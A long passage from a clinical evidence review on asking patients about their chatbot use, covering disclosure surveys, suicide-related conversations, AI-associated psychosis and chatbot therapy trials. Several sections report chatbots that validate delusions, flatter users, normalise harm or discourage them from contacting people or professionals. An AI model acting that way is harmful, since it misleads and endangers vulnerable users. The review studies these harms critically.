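A third set of figures comes from *The Third in the Room*, which the European therapy platform It's Complicated published in November 2026 after surveying 324 clients and therapy seekers and 300 therapists. The circulated figure for how many clients have told their therapist about their AI use is unreliable because the commentary that spread it contradicts itself. The headline of *Clients are supplementing therapy with AI* (Balick, 2026) says that six in ten clients have not told their therapist, but the text says that "only six in ten clients using it have told their therapist". Balick contributed a short piece to the report and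 presumably had access to it, so one of the two statements must be a slip.

The same sentence in the commentary says that most of these clients are going unnoticed, which fits the headline better. Sixty per cent would also be close to the Belgian result. But neither point establishes whether the platform's figure counts clients who had told their clinicians or those who had not. The commentary supports only the conclusion that at least four in ten had not told them.

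It's Complicated also has a commercial interest in the subject, since its business is connecting people with human therapists. Its call for participants was open to both clients and practitioners, and promoted its matching service on the same page. People who volunteer through a therapy platform are likely to think well of therapy. The sample also mixes clients with people still looking for a therapist, who may have no clinician to tell about their AI use.

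### Why people confide in a chatbot

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, November 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on motives. The researchers first analysed 230 Reddit posts in which people described distress and their use of AI. They then used the recurring themes to design a survey of 202 US adults, recruited through Prolific. All respondents had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year and had a recent mental health problem, which could be symptoms of a diagnosed condition, suicidal thoughts, self-harm or emergency care.

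About half (51.5%) had suicidal thoughts in the past year, including passive ones such as wishing not to wake up. Most (71.3%) were in therapy, taking psychiatric medication, or both.

When asked why they had turned to AI instead of a person, 62.4% said they did not want to burden or worry anyone, and 53.0% feared judgement or misunderstanding. Far fewer cited practical obstacles, with 30.7% saying professional help cost too much and 29.2% saying it was not available soon enough. Varadarajan and colleagues acknowledge that the list offered more reasons to do with relationships than with access, so the totals for the two kinds of reason cannot be compared fairly. But twice as many people chose the single item about burdening or worrying others as chose the one about cost.

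Only 40.1% said they had no one they trusted to talk to. Many of the others evidently had someone but chose not to burden them. One participant, who was in therapy, used AI to get through panic attacks for this reason.

These are reasons for confiding in a chatbot, but they may not all explain why patients don't tell their clinicians about it. Fear of burdening people probably applies more to a spouse or friend than to a professional whose job is to listen. Fear of judgement more easily explains not telling a clinician. So does the belief, held by 27.7%, that the problem was not serious enough for professional help, because a patient who thinks a worry is too minor for a therapist will also think a chat about it is too minor to mention.

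One in five (21.3%) feared what might happen if they told a professional. One participant feared that being admitted to hospital would leave nobody to look after their husband, who had Alzheimer's disease. A sympathetic tone would do little to ease that fear, because the patient is worried about what the clinician may do, and the worry may be justified.

The survey also asked participants to rank, by preference, six possible chatbot replies to someone who says they are thinking of killing themselves. Three replies offered crisis resources or a handover to a human, and three kept the conversation going. Participants with no suicidal thoughts in the past year ranked the crisis replies an average of 1.30 places higher than the others. The gap was 0.54 among those with any suicidal thoughts and 0.07 among those with two or more signs of risk. The question concerned chatbots and a hypothetical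 case, but people who are wary of a handover from a chatbot may well be wary of triggering one in a clinic.

The study also found that most participants in treatment, like most of those not in treatment, said AI had replaced some of their care. This suggests that patients in treatment don't use chatbots only to fill the gaps between sessions, though they were more likely than others to use AI as a supplement. AI was the only support used by 16.3% of participants, and 70% of them (roughly 23 of 33 people) had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, but the group is too small for a firm percentage. Varadarajan and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot had replaced other support or whether these people had none to begin with.

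When patients don't mention their chatbot use, clinicians are also likely to miss more problems among those who are most unwell. People with and without recent suicidal thoughts reported similar benefits from AI, but those with such thoughts reported more reliance on it and more harmful or destabilising experiences. In the whole sample, 54.0% reported at least one of three kinds of harmful chatbot behaviour: encouraging or normalising something harmful, discouraging them from talking to other people or professionals, or reinforcing an unfounded belief. The share was 90.5% among the 21 people who had spent time in a psychiatric hospital during the year. These figures rely on people's own recollections, and distress may affect what they remember and how they judge it.

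Clinicians also can't rely on chatbots to send patients to them. Most participants (89.1%) had seen a chatbot suggest professional or crisis support, and almost all of them approved. But those who saw such suggestions more often were no more likely to report contacting a professional afterwards. Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with about twice the odds of contacting someone trusted, though a survey at one point in time can't show that the suggestions were the cause.

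### What clinicians hear

The American Psychological Association invited more than 22,000 licensed US psychologists to take a survey between 9 and 26 April 2026. According to Sentio, 77% of those who responded said their patients were discussing AI in therapy.

But a psychologist is counted if even one patient mentions using a chatbot. Suppose a psychologist has 40 patients, and 30% of them use chatbots for their mental health, as at the German clinic described earlier. If each of those twelve users has a 12% chance of mentioning it, which is the rate among the former patients in Belgium, the chance that none of them does is 0.88 to the twelfth power, or about 22%. About 78% of such psychologists would therefore hear from at least one user. So more than three-quarters of psychologists could truthfully report that the subject comes up even if nearly nine in ten users never mention it.

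The result is close to 77% only because of the round numbers used. If 36% of users spoke up, as among the Belgians in current treatment, more than 99% of these imaginary psychologists would have heard about AI use from a patient. The model is too crude to show that American patients are even less forthcoming than the Belgians, because real caseloads vary a good deal and some psychologists mostly carry out assessments or see small children. The calculation shows only that the two sets of findings are compatible.

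The psychologists who replied may also be unrepresentative. The American Psychological Association drew its sample at random, but the completion rate was 6.3%. Psychologists whose patients talk about chatbots have more reason than others to finish a survey on chatbots, which would inflate the 77% figure.

Of the psychologists, 39% had talked with patients who used AI to diagnose themselves, and 35% had patients who used it as an additional mental health professional. Fewer knew of patients who had chatbots as friends (22%) or intimate partners (13%). Among psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 68% had noticed or discussed patients feeling supported or validated, 36% said patients were becoming dependent to some degree, and 15% said patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions. These are percentages of psychologists, not patients, so the proportion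 of patients using chatbots who become delusional could be far lower than 15%.

Just over half of the psychologists (54%) were comfortable with some patients using chatbots, and 93% had concerns about certain patients doing so. Nearly all (97%) thought chatbots could inadvertently reinforce negative behaviour or delusional beliefs, though 40% were optimistic that chatbots could help when no professional was available.

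European surveys of therapists have the same limitation. According to Balick, 72% of the therapists in *The Third in the Room* had heard at least one client talk about using AI for mental health, up from 65% a year earlier. *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) reports on a British Psychological Society survey of 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists, who had seen a 49% rise over twelve months in the number of patients using AI for support.

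Practitioners can count only the patients whose use they know about. If patients became more willing to mention chatbots, or practitioners began to ask, both numbers would go up even if no more patients had used one. Use has probably risen, but these surveys can't separate that rise from an increase in patients and practitioners talking about it.

### How often clinicians ask

None of these surveys reports how many clinicians routinely ask patients about AI. The published results of the American Psychological Association survey show what patients discussed but not who raised the subject, so they don't distinguish psychologists who ask every new patient from those who never ask but have had a patient mention AI.

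The American Psychiatric Association's *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026) covers psychiatrists' own use of AI and their opinions of it, but does not report whether they ask patients about AI use. More than 2,000 practising members in the United States and Canada responded in January and early February 2026. Half of the psychiatrists expected AI to worsen mental health in society at large, while 24% expected it to improve it. They were more hopeful about some uses. 54% said AI would be useful for treating depression and 59% said the same for anxiety, but 59% said it would not be useful for eating disorders.

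The share of members who use AI for their notes is 26% in the American Psychiatric Association's press release on the survey and 20% in its infographic, *AI in Psychiatric Practice* (2026). The discrepancy matters little here, because using AI for notes doesn't show whether a psychiatrist asks patients about ChatGPT.

Eighty per cent of the psychiatrists surveyed were very or moderately concerned that mental health professionals lack adequate training in AI, and only 18% considered themselves very informed. Some may be reluctant to ask patients about AI use because they feel unable to discuss it, although the survey did not test this.

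The Belgian results suggest indirectly that therapists seldom asked these volunteers about chatbot use between October 2025 and March 2026, before Saba and Weeks published their article. If a therapist had asked the 71 current patients who had not told, each would have had to deny using a chatbot or avoid the question. A few may have done so, but it is hard to believe that most did. No comparable evidence shows whether clinicians have changed their habits since.

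There is slightly more evidence on how clinicians respond once they know a patient uses AI. Torous directs the digital psychiatry division at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Harvard teaching hospital. In *How to Talk to Patients About Their AI Use*, he describes an exercise in which his team sent more than 100 mental health clinicians a short case and asked how they would respond. In the version he prints, a man in treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety has stopped going to a weekly support group that used to help him. He says he spends several hours each night talking to a chatbot, adding, "It understands me better than anyone."

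Most of the clinicians responded with curiosity, which is what Saba and Weeks recommend. But according to Torous, their curiosity was unfocused, and many did not ask basic questions about how much the man used the chatbot and in what pattern. Torous calls this a "teachable gap" and has since written a list of questions to address it.

The exercise is suggestive, but Torous gives no counts, no scoring method and no definition of a missed question. The case as printed also states the amount of use, so some clinicians may have seen no need to ask about it. They still had reason to ask whether the man was losing sleep, and whether he started using the chatbot before or after he gave up the group. Torous calls the case a "pre-screening vignette", which suggests that the clinicians were applying for a programme, perhaps his group's training on the subject. If so, they were more interested in AI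 than most of their colleagues, and typical clinicians might do worse.

The patient in the case has already disclosed his chatbot use, so the exercise doesn't show whether any of these clinicians would have asked a patient who hadn't mentioned it. A man who trains clinicians reports that, in his experience and theirs, patients often don't mention chatbot use unprompted.

### Whether a direct question would bring it out

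None of these surveys compared patients whose clinician asked with similar patients whose clinician did not, so they cannot show whether asking works. The closest test is the German clinic's written question, to which 245 of 1,048 new patients answered yes. If the researchers' estimate for those who left it blank is right, and everyone who answered no was telling the truth, about 315 of the patients had used a chatbot for their mental health and the question identified roughly three-quarters of them.

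Among 100 such patients, about 30 would be users, and 23 of them would report it on the form at the first visit. If they behaved like the Belgians in current treatment, only 11 would tell their therapist at any point. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different countries and different kinds of patients, and because ticking a box is easier than telling a therapist in person. Even so, the difference is large enough that asking directly probably reveals a good deal of use that would otherwise stay hidden.

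How much patients disclose when asked about their AI use will depend on why they hadn't mentioned it. Sentio's research found that many don't think to. Doctors have a similar problem with herbal remedies. A patient who is asked about medicines may leave out St John's wort because it came from a health food shop, but has nothing to hide and will answer readily once asked about herbal products. Asking specifically about chatbots should work the same way.

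Patients who are keeping a secret can lie when asked directly. According to Balick's account of *The Third in the Room*, 47% of clients who used AI found it easier to open up to a chatbot than to a therapist, and 13% found it harder. Some of that 47% will have told the chatbot things they have decided not to tell the therapist. They may admit to using ChatGPT, particularly if the clinician has just said that many people do, but not say what they talk to it about.

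A clinician who asks about AI use is likely to learn more about whether a patient uses chatbots than about what the patient confides to them. Varadarajan and colleagues advise clinicians to also ask whether the patient worries about burdening others and how comfortable the patient feels telling a professional when something is wrong. With a patient who is caring for a husband with Alzheimer's, it may be useful to discuss what would happen after an honest answer, including who would look after him.

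## What a patient's AI use can tell a clinician

Asking patients about their AI use is worthwhile only if the answers can affect treatment. Saba and Weeks's case depends on the premise that a patient's chatbot use shows what the patient needs and sometimes what the patient is avoiding. People often confuse this claim about information with claims that chatbots help or harm patients.

To show that chatbots help or harm people, researchers have to compare people who use them with similar people who don't, ideally after assigning them at random. It takes much less evidence to show that a patient's chatbot use can inform a clinician. A therapist can learn a great deal from a patient's diary without knowing whether diaries are good for people, and the same could be true of a patient's conversations with ChatGPT. Clinicians can therefore have a good reason to ask about AI use even while the evidence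 on help and harm is weak.

### What the conversations can show

Nadkarni and colleagues open their guide with the case of a 27-year-old paralegal who has generalised anxiety disorder. By her latest visit, her score on a standard anxiety questionnaire has risen from 6 to 16 out of 21, and her depression score from 5 to 14 out of 27. She doesn't want a higher dose of medication because of the side effects, and she hasn't found a therapist. In the meantime, she relies on a chatbot throughout the day, including for help with emails to colleagues and tensions in her team.

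The clinician already knows from the scores that the patient is worse, and the patient says that new colleagues are undermining her. From her chatbot use, the clinician learns that she now relies on outside help for ordinary exchanges at work, which a therapist could work on directly. Her chatbot use also suggests that she would take up talking therapy if someone found her a place. She believes the chatbot has made her more self-aware, and she may be right, but the clinician can use this information even if she is wrong.

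Sometimes the patient's own messages matter more than the chatbot's replies. When a patient reports a ChatGPT diagnosis of bipolar disorder, Kahlon and colleagues advise asking what the patient typed, because the prompt "frequently contains the diagnosis". If the patient described sleeping two hours a night for a week and feeling wonderful, the clinician should look for mania regardless of the chatbot's answer. Other explanations are more likely if the patient described moods that change several times a day after arguments with a partner.

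Asking about chatbot use can also help a clinician work out why a treatment isn't working. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. Six weeks of antipsychotic medication brought only limited improvement. His parents noticed that he was becoming more secretive, and he had begun to spend most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. Knowing this would give a psychiatrist reason to check, before changing the drug, whether the conversations were reinforcing his beliefs and whether he was still taking his tablets.

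Clinicians publish cases like these because they are instructive, so the cases don't show how often a patient's answer changes treatment. Kahlon and colleagues found very few studies that followed patients over time to see how AI use affects diagnosis or treatment. For many patients, the answer won't affect either. Someone who once asked Gemini about an antidepressant's side effects was probably worried about them, and a minute's conversation will address that worry.

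### Suicidal thoughts told to a chatbot

The most important thing a clinician could learn is that a patient has told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts and has told nobody else. The usual figure for how often people raise suicide with ChatGPT comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). OpenAI estimated that each week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users, or one in 670, write something containing "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent".

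Some later accounts describe OpenAI's 0.15% figure more broadly than OpenAI did. Kahlon and colleagues, for example, write that 0.15% of users expressed suicidal ideation, which also covers thoughts of suicide without any plan. OpenAI counted ideation only in a separate estimate, that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent.

OpenAI called the work an initial analysis and warned that small differences in method could change the result considerably. Its detection system also has to accept some false alarms to catch most of the real cases, and even a small error rate matters when the cases are rare. OpenAI gave no error rates with its estimate, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose that one user in 1,000 writes about a suicidal plan in a given week, and that the system catches 90% of these users but wrongly flags six in every 10,000 of the others.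 It would then flag 0.15% of all users, and four in ten of those flags would be false alarms.

The estimate is now more than a year old. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described changes to how ChatGPT handles suicidal conversations but gave no new figure. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (August 2026) multiplied the same 0.15% by 900 million weekly users to get about 1.35 million people a week. The user count, which OpenAI reported in *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), is more recent than the percentage, so the result is only a rough guide.

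OpenAI also couldn't tell how many of these people had confided in a clinician, relative or friend. Sophie Rottenberg, the subject of the NPR piece, apparently had not. She was a 29-year-old public health policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025. Her mother, Laura Reiley, told NPR that her daughter's therapist "had no idea that she was suicidal". Months after Rottenberg's death, her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT on her laptop, in which it played a therapist called Harry. ChatGPT had suggested a crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it.

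Reiley believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. Nobody can test that in a single case, because Rottenberg might have told no one even if she had never used ChatGPT. But her conversations with it contained information that her therapist needed and did not have. Asking about AI use might have revealed that information, or she might have hidden her AI use too, so a clinician who asks about chatbots still has to ask directly about suicide.

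### Whether chatbots help

The best evidence that chatbots can help comes from products that few patients use. Kahlon and colleagues cite a 2026 meta-analysis by Gong and co-authors, which pooled 29 randomised trials in adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety. The trials tested chatbots designed around cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which patients learn to check their negative thoughts against evidence. Compared with control groups, chatbot users had a moderate reduction in depressive symptoms (Hedges' g = −0.55, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.40) and a small reduction in anxiety (g = −0.26, −0.37 to −0.14).

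Hedges' g is the difference between the averages of two groups, measured in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of −0.55 means about 71% of chatbot users had milder depression than the average person in the control group. For anxiety, the share was about 60%. If the chatbots had no effect, both shares would be 50%.

The benefits had shrunk by follow-up, and the overall certainty of the evidence was very low to low. Nadkarni and colleagues cite another meta-analysis, of 18 trials with 3,477 participants, which found smaller effects (−0.26 for depression and −0.19 for anxiety) and no substantial benefit after three months. They also note that trials of generative chatbots compared them with waiting lists, information or educational apps rather than treatment by an expert clinician. A waiting list is easier to outperform than a therapist. Several of the trials had company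 sponsors or tested proprietary products, which adds a risk of selective reporting.

None of this carries over easily to ChatGPT. CBT works partly by challenging what patients believe about themselves, and Kahlon and colleagues point out that structured CBT chatbots do this by protocol. The simplest ones follow a decision tree, so their designers have decided in advance how the program will respond to someone who says they ruin everything. A general-purpose chatbot writes a new reply each time and may well agree with them.

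People also use the products differently. In one trial that Nadkarni and colleagues describe, students had up to 20 sessions of self-help over two weeks. Someone who writes to ChatGPT whenever they feel anxious has no course to complete and no obvious stopping point. Trials in adults with depression or anxiety also provide little evidence about patients with psychosis, who may respond quite differently to the same conversation.

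One trial tested a generative chatbot, which is closer to what patients use. The 106 people who used it improved more over four weeks than the 104 in the control group, and they rated their bond with it about as highly as people rate their bond with a human therapist. The chatbot's developers had trained it specifically for mental health, so the result doesn't show that ChatGPT would do as well. It does suggest that a chatbot that generates its own replies can help people.

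Patients who say ChatGPT helps them may be right, but the trials can't confirm it. A clinician can learn more by asking them what has changed since they started using it, such as whether they are sleeping better or seeing friends again.

### Daily use and depression

The largest study of AI use and depression can't show whether one causes the other. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) analysed an online survey of 20,847 people from April and May 2025. Participants reported how often they used AI and completed the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about depressive symptoms over the past two weeks. The 10.3% who used AI at least daily had 1.29 times the odds of at least moderate depression compared with the other participants (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.46).

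Kahlon and colleagues describe this as a 30% greater risk, but an odds ratio like this one overstates the increase in risk when a condition is common. Among people who used AI less than daily, about 26% had at least moderate depression. Multiplying their odds by 1.29 gives about 31%, an increase of five percentage points. In the original paper's detailed results, the link was strongest at ages 45 to 64, with an odds ratio of 1.54, and was not significant at ages 18 to 24. Yet Kahlon and colleagues write that the problem was more prominent among young adults, and the original paper's summary also highlights "younger users."

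Heavy AI use might make people depressed, for instance if it replaces time with friends. Depressed people might also turn to AI because they are lonely or awake at night. Or something else, such as losing a job, might lead to both. Perlis and colleagues say their results fit all three explanations equally well. They adjusted for age, income, education and other background differences, and social media use did not explain the link. However, they could not rule out the influence of earlier psychiatric diagnoses.

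People who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher on the 27-point PHQ-9 depression scale than people who never used it, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. If AI use itself caused depression, the heavier users would probably have the higher scores. The difference between the two groups is well within chance, so it doesn't settle the question, but there is no sign of scores rising further at the highest levels of use.

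When the researchers separated personal use from use for work or school, only personal use was linked to depressive symptoms. But the survey didn't distinguish between kinds of personal use, which could include planning a holiday or discussing a divorce.

*Beyond Frequency*, a 2026 survey of Chinese university students, compared eight purposes for using generative AI. Students who used it more often were no more depressed than others. Those who used it to search for information had slightly fewer depressive symptoms, and those who used it for chat or companionship had slightly more. But help with writing and programming had slightly stronger links to symptoms than companionship did, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that confiding in a chatbot is the harmful part. All eight purposes together explained only about two per cent of the variation in symptoms.

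How often a patient uses AI is a poor guide to whether they are depressed. In the American survey, 68% of daily users scored below the threshold for moderate depression, while about a quarter of other respondents scored above it. A clinician who wants to know whether a patient is depressed should use the PHQ-9. Asking about AI is more useful for learning what is on the patient's mind.

### What clinicians have written in patients' records

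The most serious concern is AI-associated psychosis, a label for delusions or other psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen during heavy chatbot use. It is not a diagnosis, and it doesn't establish that the chatbot caused the symptoms. Most early accounts came from the news media, so two research groups searched patients' health records for cases.

In a 2026 study summarised in Aarhus University's *New research*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the notes of 53,974 patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 alternative spellings. The patients had all had contact with a Danish regional psychiatric service between September 2022 and June 2025. The terms appeared in the notes of 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these notes independently, discussed any disagreements, and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients. Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients),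 followed by suicidality or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). The notes also described 32 patients who had used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely, and 20 who had used them for practical tasks.

The 38 patients make up 0.07% of the total, but this figure doesn't measure the rate of harm, because records contain only what clinicians learned and chose to write down. Only about 0.2% of the Danish patients had a note mentioning a chatbot. At the German clinic described earlier, 30% of new patients who answered a written question said they had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Some of this gap is because the Danish search period began before ChatGPT existed and covered years when fewer people used it. Much of the rest is probably because clinicians didn't ask or didn't record the answer.

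Of the 126 patients, 38 seemed to come to harm, but this 30% is not a reliable estimate of how often chatbots harm users, because a psychiatrist is more likely to record that ChatGPT confirmed a patient's paranoia than that it suggested a recipe. Østergaard, who led the research, told Aarhus University that the cases are "the tip of the iceberg". He is probably right that many more went undetected, but a great deal of harmless use did too. He urges caution for people with severe illnesses such as schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, and he thinks clinicians should discuss chatbots with their patients.

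In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) looked specifically for psychosis in the records of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, using notes from December 2022 to April 2026. They identified 28 patients (0.013%) whose psychosis appeared to worsen with chatbot use. The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 of them and to have set off symptoms in only three who were previously healthy.

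Of the 28 patients, 17 (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients whose chatbot use was neutral. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. But people in a first episode often type their delusional worries into search engines, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, and some may now use a chatbot instead. In either case, the conversations could contain the earliest written evidence of the illness, so a clinician assessing a possible first episode has a particularly good reason to ask about them.

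Bergson and colleagues also say that their figure of 0.013% converges with an OpenAI estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two percentages measure different things, so even an exact match would have been a coincidence. The hospital figure is the share of patients whose clinicians recorded a harmful interaction over more than three years. OpenAI's is the share of users who show possible symptoms in a single week, whether or not ChatGPT has made those symptoms worse.

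Case reports provide more detail but usually don't rule out other causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. Shah and Morrin attribute the episode, which the chatbot seems to have reinforced, to substance use. The patient in *You're Not Crazy* was a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania, but she was taking methylphenidate, a stimulant that can occasionally cause psychotic symptoms.

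### A man who read safety advice as a warning

A chatbot's replies can become part of a psychotic episode even when nothing is wrong with them. Kahlon and colleagues summarise a 2026 case report by Başaran and Coşar about a 33-year-old man with schizophrenia who had been stable on the antipsychotic paliperidone. He began asking ChatGPT routine questions about home safety and received generic advice. Over time he came to read the replies as personal warnings. He stopped taking his medication and checked things more and more.

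By the time he came for treatment, he had relapsed and scored 102 on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, which rates the severity of schizophrenia symptoms from 30 to 210.

Başaran and Coşar think several processes combined. The man attributed human intentions to the chatbot, had reasoning biases that favoured his interpretation, and experienced aberrant salience, in which ordinary things seem personally significant. Their explanation doesn't include sycophancy. A reviewer who searched the transcript for flattery or dangerous advice might have found only sensible reminders, so a clinician has to ask about both the content of the replies and what the patient thinks they mean.

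The case can't show that ChatGPT caused the relapse. The man may already have been becoming unwell, in which case he might have found similar warnings in a television programme or a leaflet about smoke alarms. But if his clinician had heard about the warnings before he stopped his medication, the clinician would have had a chance to intervene. Başaran and Coşar recommend a structured assessment of chatbot use in routine psychiatric evaluation. They also advise clinicians to address such misreadings directly in therapy and make sure patients continue their antipsychotic treatment.

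### One agreeable reply in five conditions

A chatbot may tell a worried user that their feelings make sense and that they have handled things well. For most people this is harmless and perhaps kind. Torous and a group of more than a dozen clinicians discussed how such replies might affect people with particular conditions. They drew their conclusions from their clinical knowledge of each illness and what they know about chatbots, and did not measure what happened to patients.

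In obsessive-compulsive disorder, a chatbot's reply acts as reassurance, which strengthens the need for more. Clinicians know this cycle well from patients who seek reassurance from relatives, so the reasoning is strong. The Danish researchers found fewer than five patients whose main chatbot-related problem was obsessions or compulsions. This shows that clinicians have seen the problem, but it doesn't show how common it is.

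A chatbot reply that might help another patient may endorse a harmful rule about food for someone with an eating disorder. A patient who writes that they skipped lunch and feel in control needs someone to question this, and Torous's group worry that a chatbot will affirm it. The five eating disorder cases in the Danish records are consistent with that concern, as are the four German patients who described using chatbots to count calories or plan weight loss. Neither study compared these patients with similar people who didn't use chatbots.

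In depression, the group worry more about the length of the conversation than about any single reply. Depressed people often ruminate, going over the same negative thoughts repeatedly, and a chatbot can continue for as long as the user does, even after a friend would have changed the subject. Torous writes that chatbots "will support rumination", which is more certain than the evidence allows. Perlis and colleagues measured a link between depressive symptoms and AI use in general, but they didn't study rumination. The CBT trials also show that some conversations with a chatbot can reduce depressive symptoms.

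If a patient avoids social contact, a chatbot that always seems understanding may make other people seem harder to deal with, and the patient may withdraw further. Some measured evidence supports part of this. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives*, a 2026 review, reports that flattering replies made users more confident in their own beliefs and less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts with other people. The finding was about chatbot users, not patients with social anxiety. Some of those patients may use a chatbot to rehearse a conversation they would otherwise avoid.

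A chatbot that agrees with a user in psychosis can treat a delusion as fact, and researchers have tested how often this happens. Shen and colleagues gave several versions of ChatGPT prompts that expressed psychotic ideas. According to Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations*, every version gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies at a rate the researchers considered unacceptable in a clinical context. NEI's *This Month in Psychopharmacology* reports that these replies were significantly worse than replies to ordinary prompts, although newer models did somewhat better. The scoping review of chatbot harms describes another simulation, in which Yeung and colleagues found that chatbots were especially likely to reinforce delusions expressed subtly.

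These experiments measured the replies, not their effect on people with psychosis. Evidence that such replies make patients worse still comes from case reports and clinical notes. The scoping review found seven articles on AI-associated psychosis. Six were conceptual, and the seventh was the simulation by Yeung and colleagues.

The replies also change as companies update their models. Bergson and colleagues cite simulations in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations, while the later GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge delusional ideas. By May 2026 ChatGPT's default model was GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI reported further improvements in how it handled suicide, self-harm and threats to others, but gave no results for delusions. A clinician can't assume that published tests apply to the chatbot a patient is using now, and may learn more by sitting down with the patient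 to read one of their recent chatbot conversations.

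## Whether AI use belongs beside sleep, diet and alcohol

News reports introduced Saba and Weeks's proposal by comparing AI use with sleep, diet, exercise and alcohol. The comparison makes a new question sound familiar, but clinicians approach these subjects differently. For alcohol, they have a scored test, agreed limits and a form of counselling that trials have shown to work. They often ask about sleep and diet simply to understand the patient's life. AI use currently belongs with sleep and diet, because clinicians have good reasons to ask about it but no way to score the answer.

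### Asking, screening and diagnosing

A routine question has no score, whereas a screening test uses a cut-off to pick out people who probably have a problem. Neither gives a diagnosis. The clinician makes one through a diagnostic assessment, which usually means checking the person's history against published criteria.

In a single appointment, a clinician may ask whether a patient drinks, score the answers to a few questions about how much, and, if the score is high, go through the eleven criteria for alcohol use disorder. A patient who meets at least two has the disorder.

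Saba and Weeks propose only that clinicians routinely ask about AI use. Their opening paragraph, which the Center for Deployment Psychology reprints, refers to "conversations" three times and never to screening. Most headlines used "ask" or "talk", and in Chatterjee's broadcast the proposal is that therapists "regularly ask" about it.

The word "screening" comes mainly from later clinical writing. Kahlon and colleagues title one of their recommendations "Screening for AI Use Should Become Routine", although they suggest open-ended questions and their search found no validated screening ones. A *Clinical Summary* of the primary care guide by Nadkarni and colleagues tells doctors to "screen for dependence and safety risks". Either could easily lead readers to conclude that a scored test exists.

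Alexandre Hudon of the Université de Montréal and his co-authors are more careful in *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI*. They write that their interview guide is not a screening instrument, but they also list "Screening and referral" as a teaching goal for family physicians.

The difference between a screening test and a routine question matters because patients and clinicians act on screening results. Someone who screens negative may stop worrying, while someone who screens positive may face further appointments and a label in their medical record. A screening test therefore needs evidence that it does more good than harm, whereas a routine question only has to produce useful answers often enough to justify the time it takes.

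### Alcohol has a test and a treatment

The AUDIT-C is a three-question test for unhealthy drinking. According to the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, it is a modified version of a ten-question test from the World Health Organization. The questions cover how often the patient drank alcohol in the past year, how many drinks they had on a typical drinking day, and how often they had six or more on one occasion. Each answer is scored from 0 to 4, for a total of 0 to 12. The US Department of Veterans Affairs counts 4 or more as positive in men and 3 or more in women.

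A positive result is not a diagnosis. Someone who drinks one glass of wine every evening scores 4 points for frequency and none on the other two questions, enough for a positive result in either sex. But the US definition of heavy drinking starts above seven drinks a week for women and above fourteen for men under 65, so this person is not a heavy drinker. The result is common enough that the department's *Alcohol FAQs* has an entry on it. ACHI's *Task force releases draft recommendation to screen all adults* explains that clinicians should follow a positive screen with a fuller assessment.

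Bush, Kivlahan and colleagues (1998), in *The AUDIT Alcohol Consumption Questions (AUDIT-C)*, tested these three questions against more detailed interviews to see how well the questions identified heavy drinkers and people with active alcohol abuse or dependence. They mailed questionnaires to patients of three Veterans Affairs clinics and selected 447 of those who drank for telephone interviews. Many studies have followed. Delaney, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistencies between alcohol screening results based on AUDIT-C scores and reported drinking*, call the test "extensively validated", though they were studying patients whose scores conflict with the drinking they report.

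Clinicians can also offer counselling to patients who screen positive for unhealthy alcohol use. AHRQ's *Screening and Behavioral Counseling Interventions to Reduce Unhealthy Alcohol Use* (2025), a draft review for the US government's health research agency, covers 79 randomised trials of counselling in adults. In the 38 trials that measured weekly drinking comparably, people who received counselling cut down by 1.6 more drinks a week than the control groups (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 2.2). None of the seven adult trials that reported on harms found any.

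The control groups also cut down, by a median of 2.3 drinks a week, compared with 3.6 in the counselling groups. People may join a trial when their drinking is at its worst, or drink less because researchers keep asking about it. If researchers tested a conversation about AI without a control group, they could easily credit it with improvements it didn't cause.

Even for alcohol, there is little direct evidence that screening itself helps. The reviewers found one trial, which compared 3,849 pregnant women before and after clinics introduced screening. Abstinence was 89.7% before and 90.7% after, a difference easily explained by chance. Because nine in ten women already abstained, the trial had little room to show a benefit. The case for screening therefore rests on separate findings that short questionnaires identify unhealthy drinkers and that counselling helps them drink less, though there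 is little evidence that counselling also improves their health.

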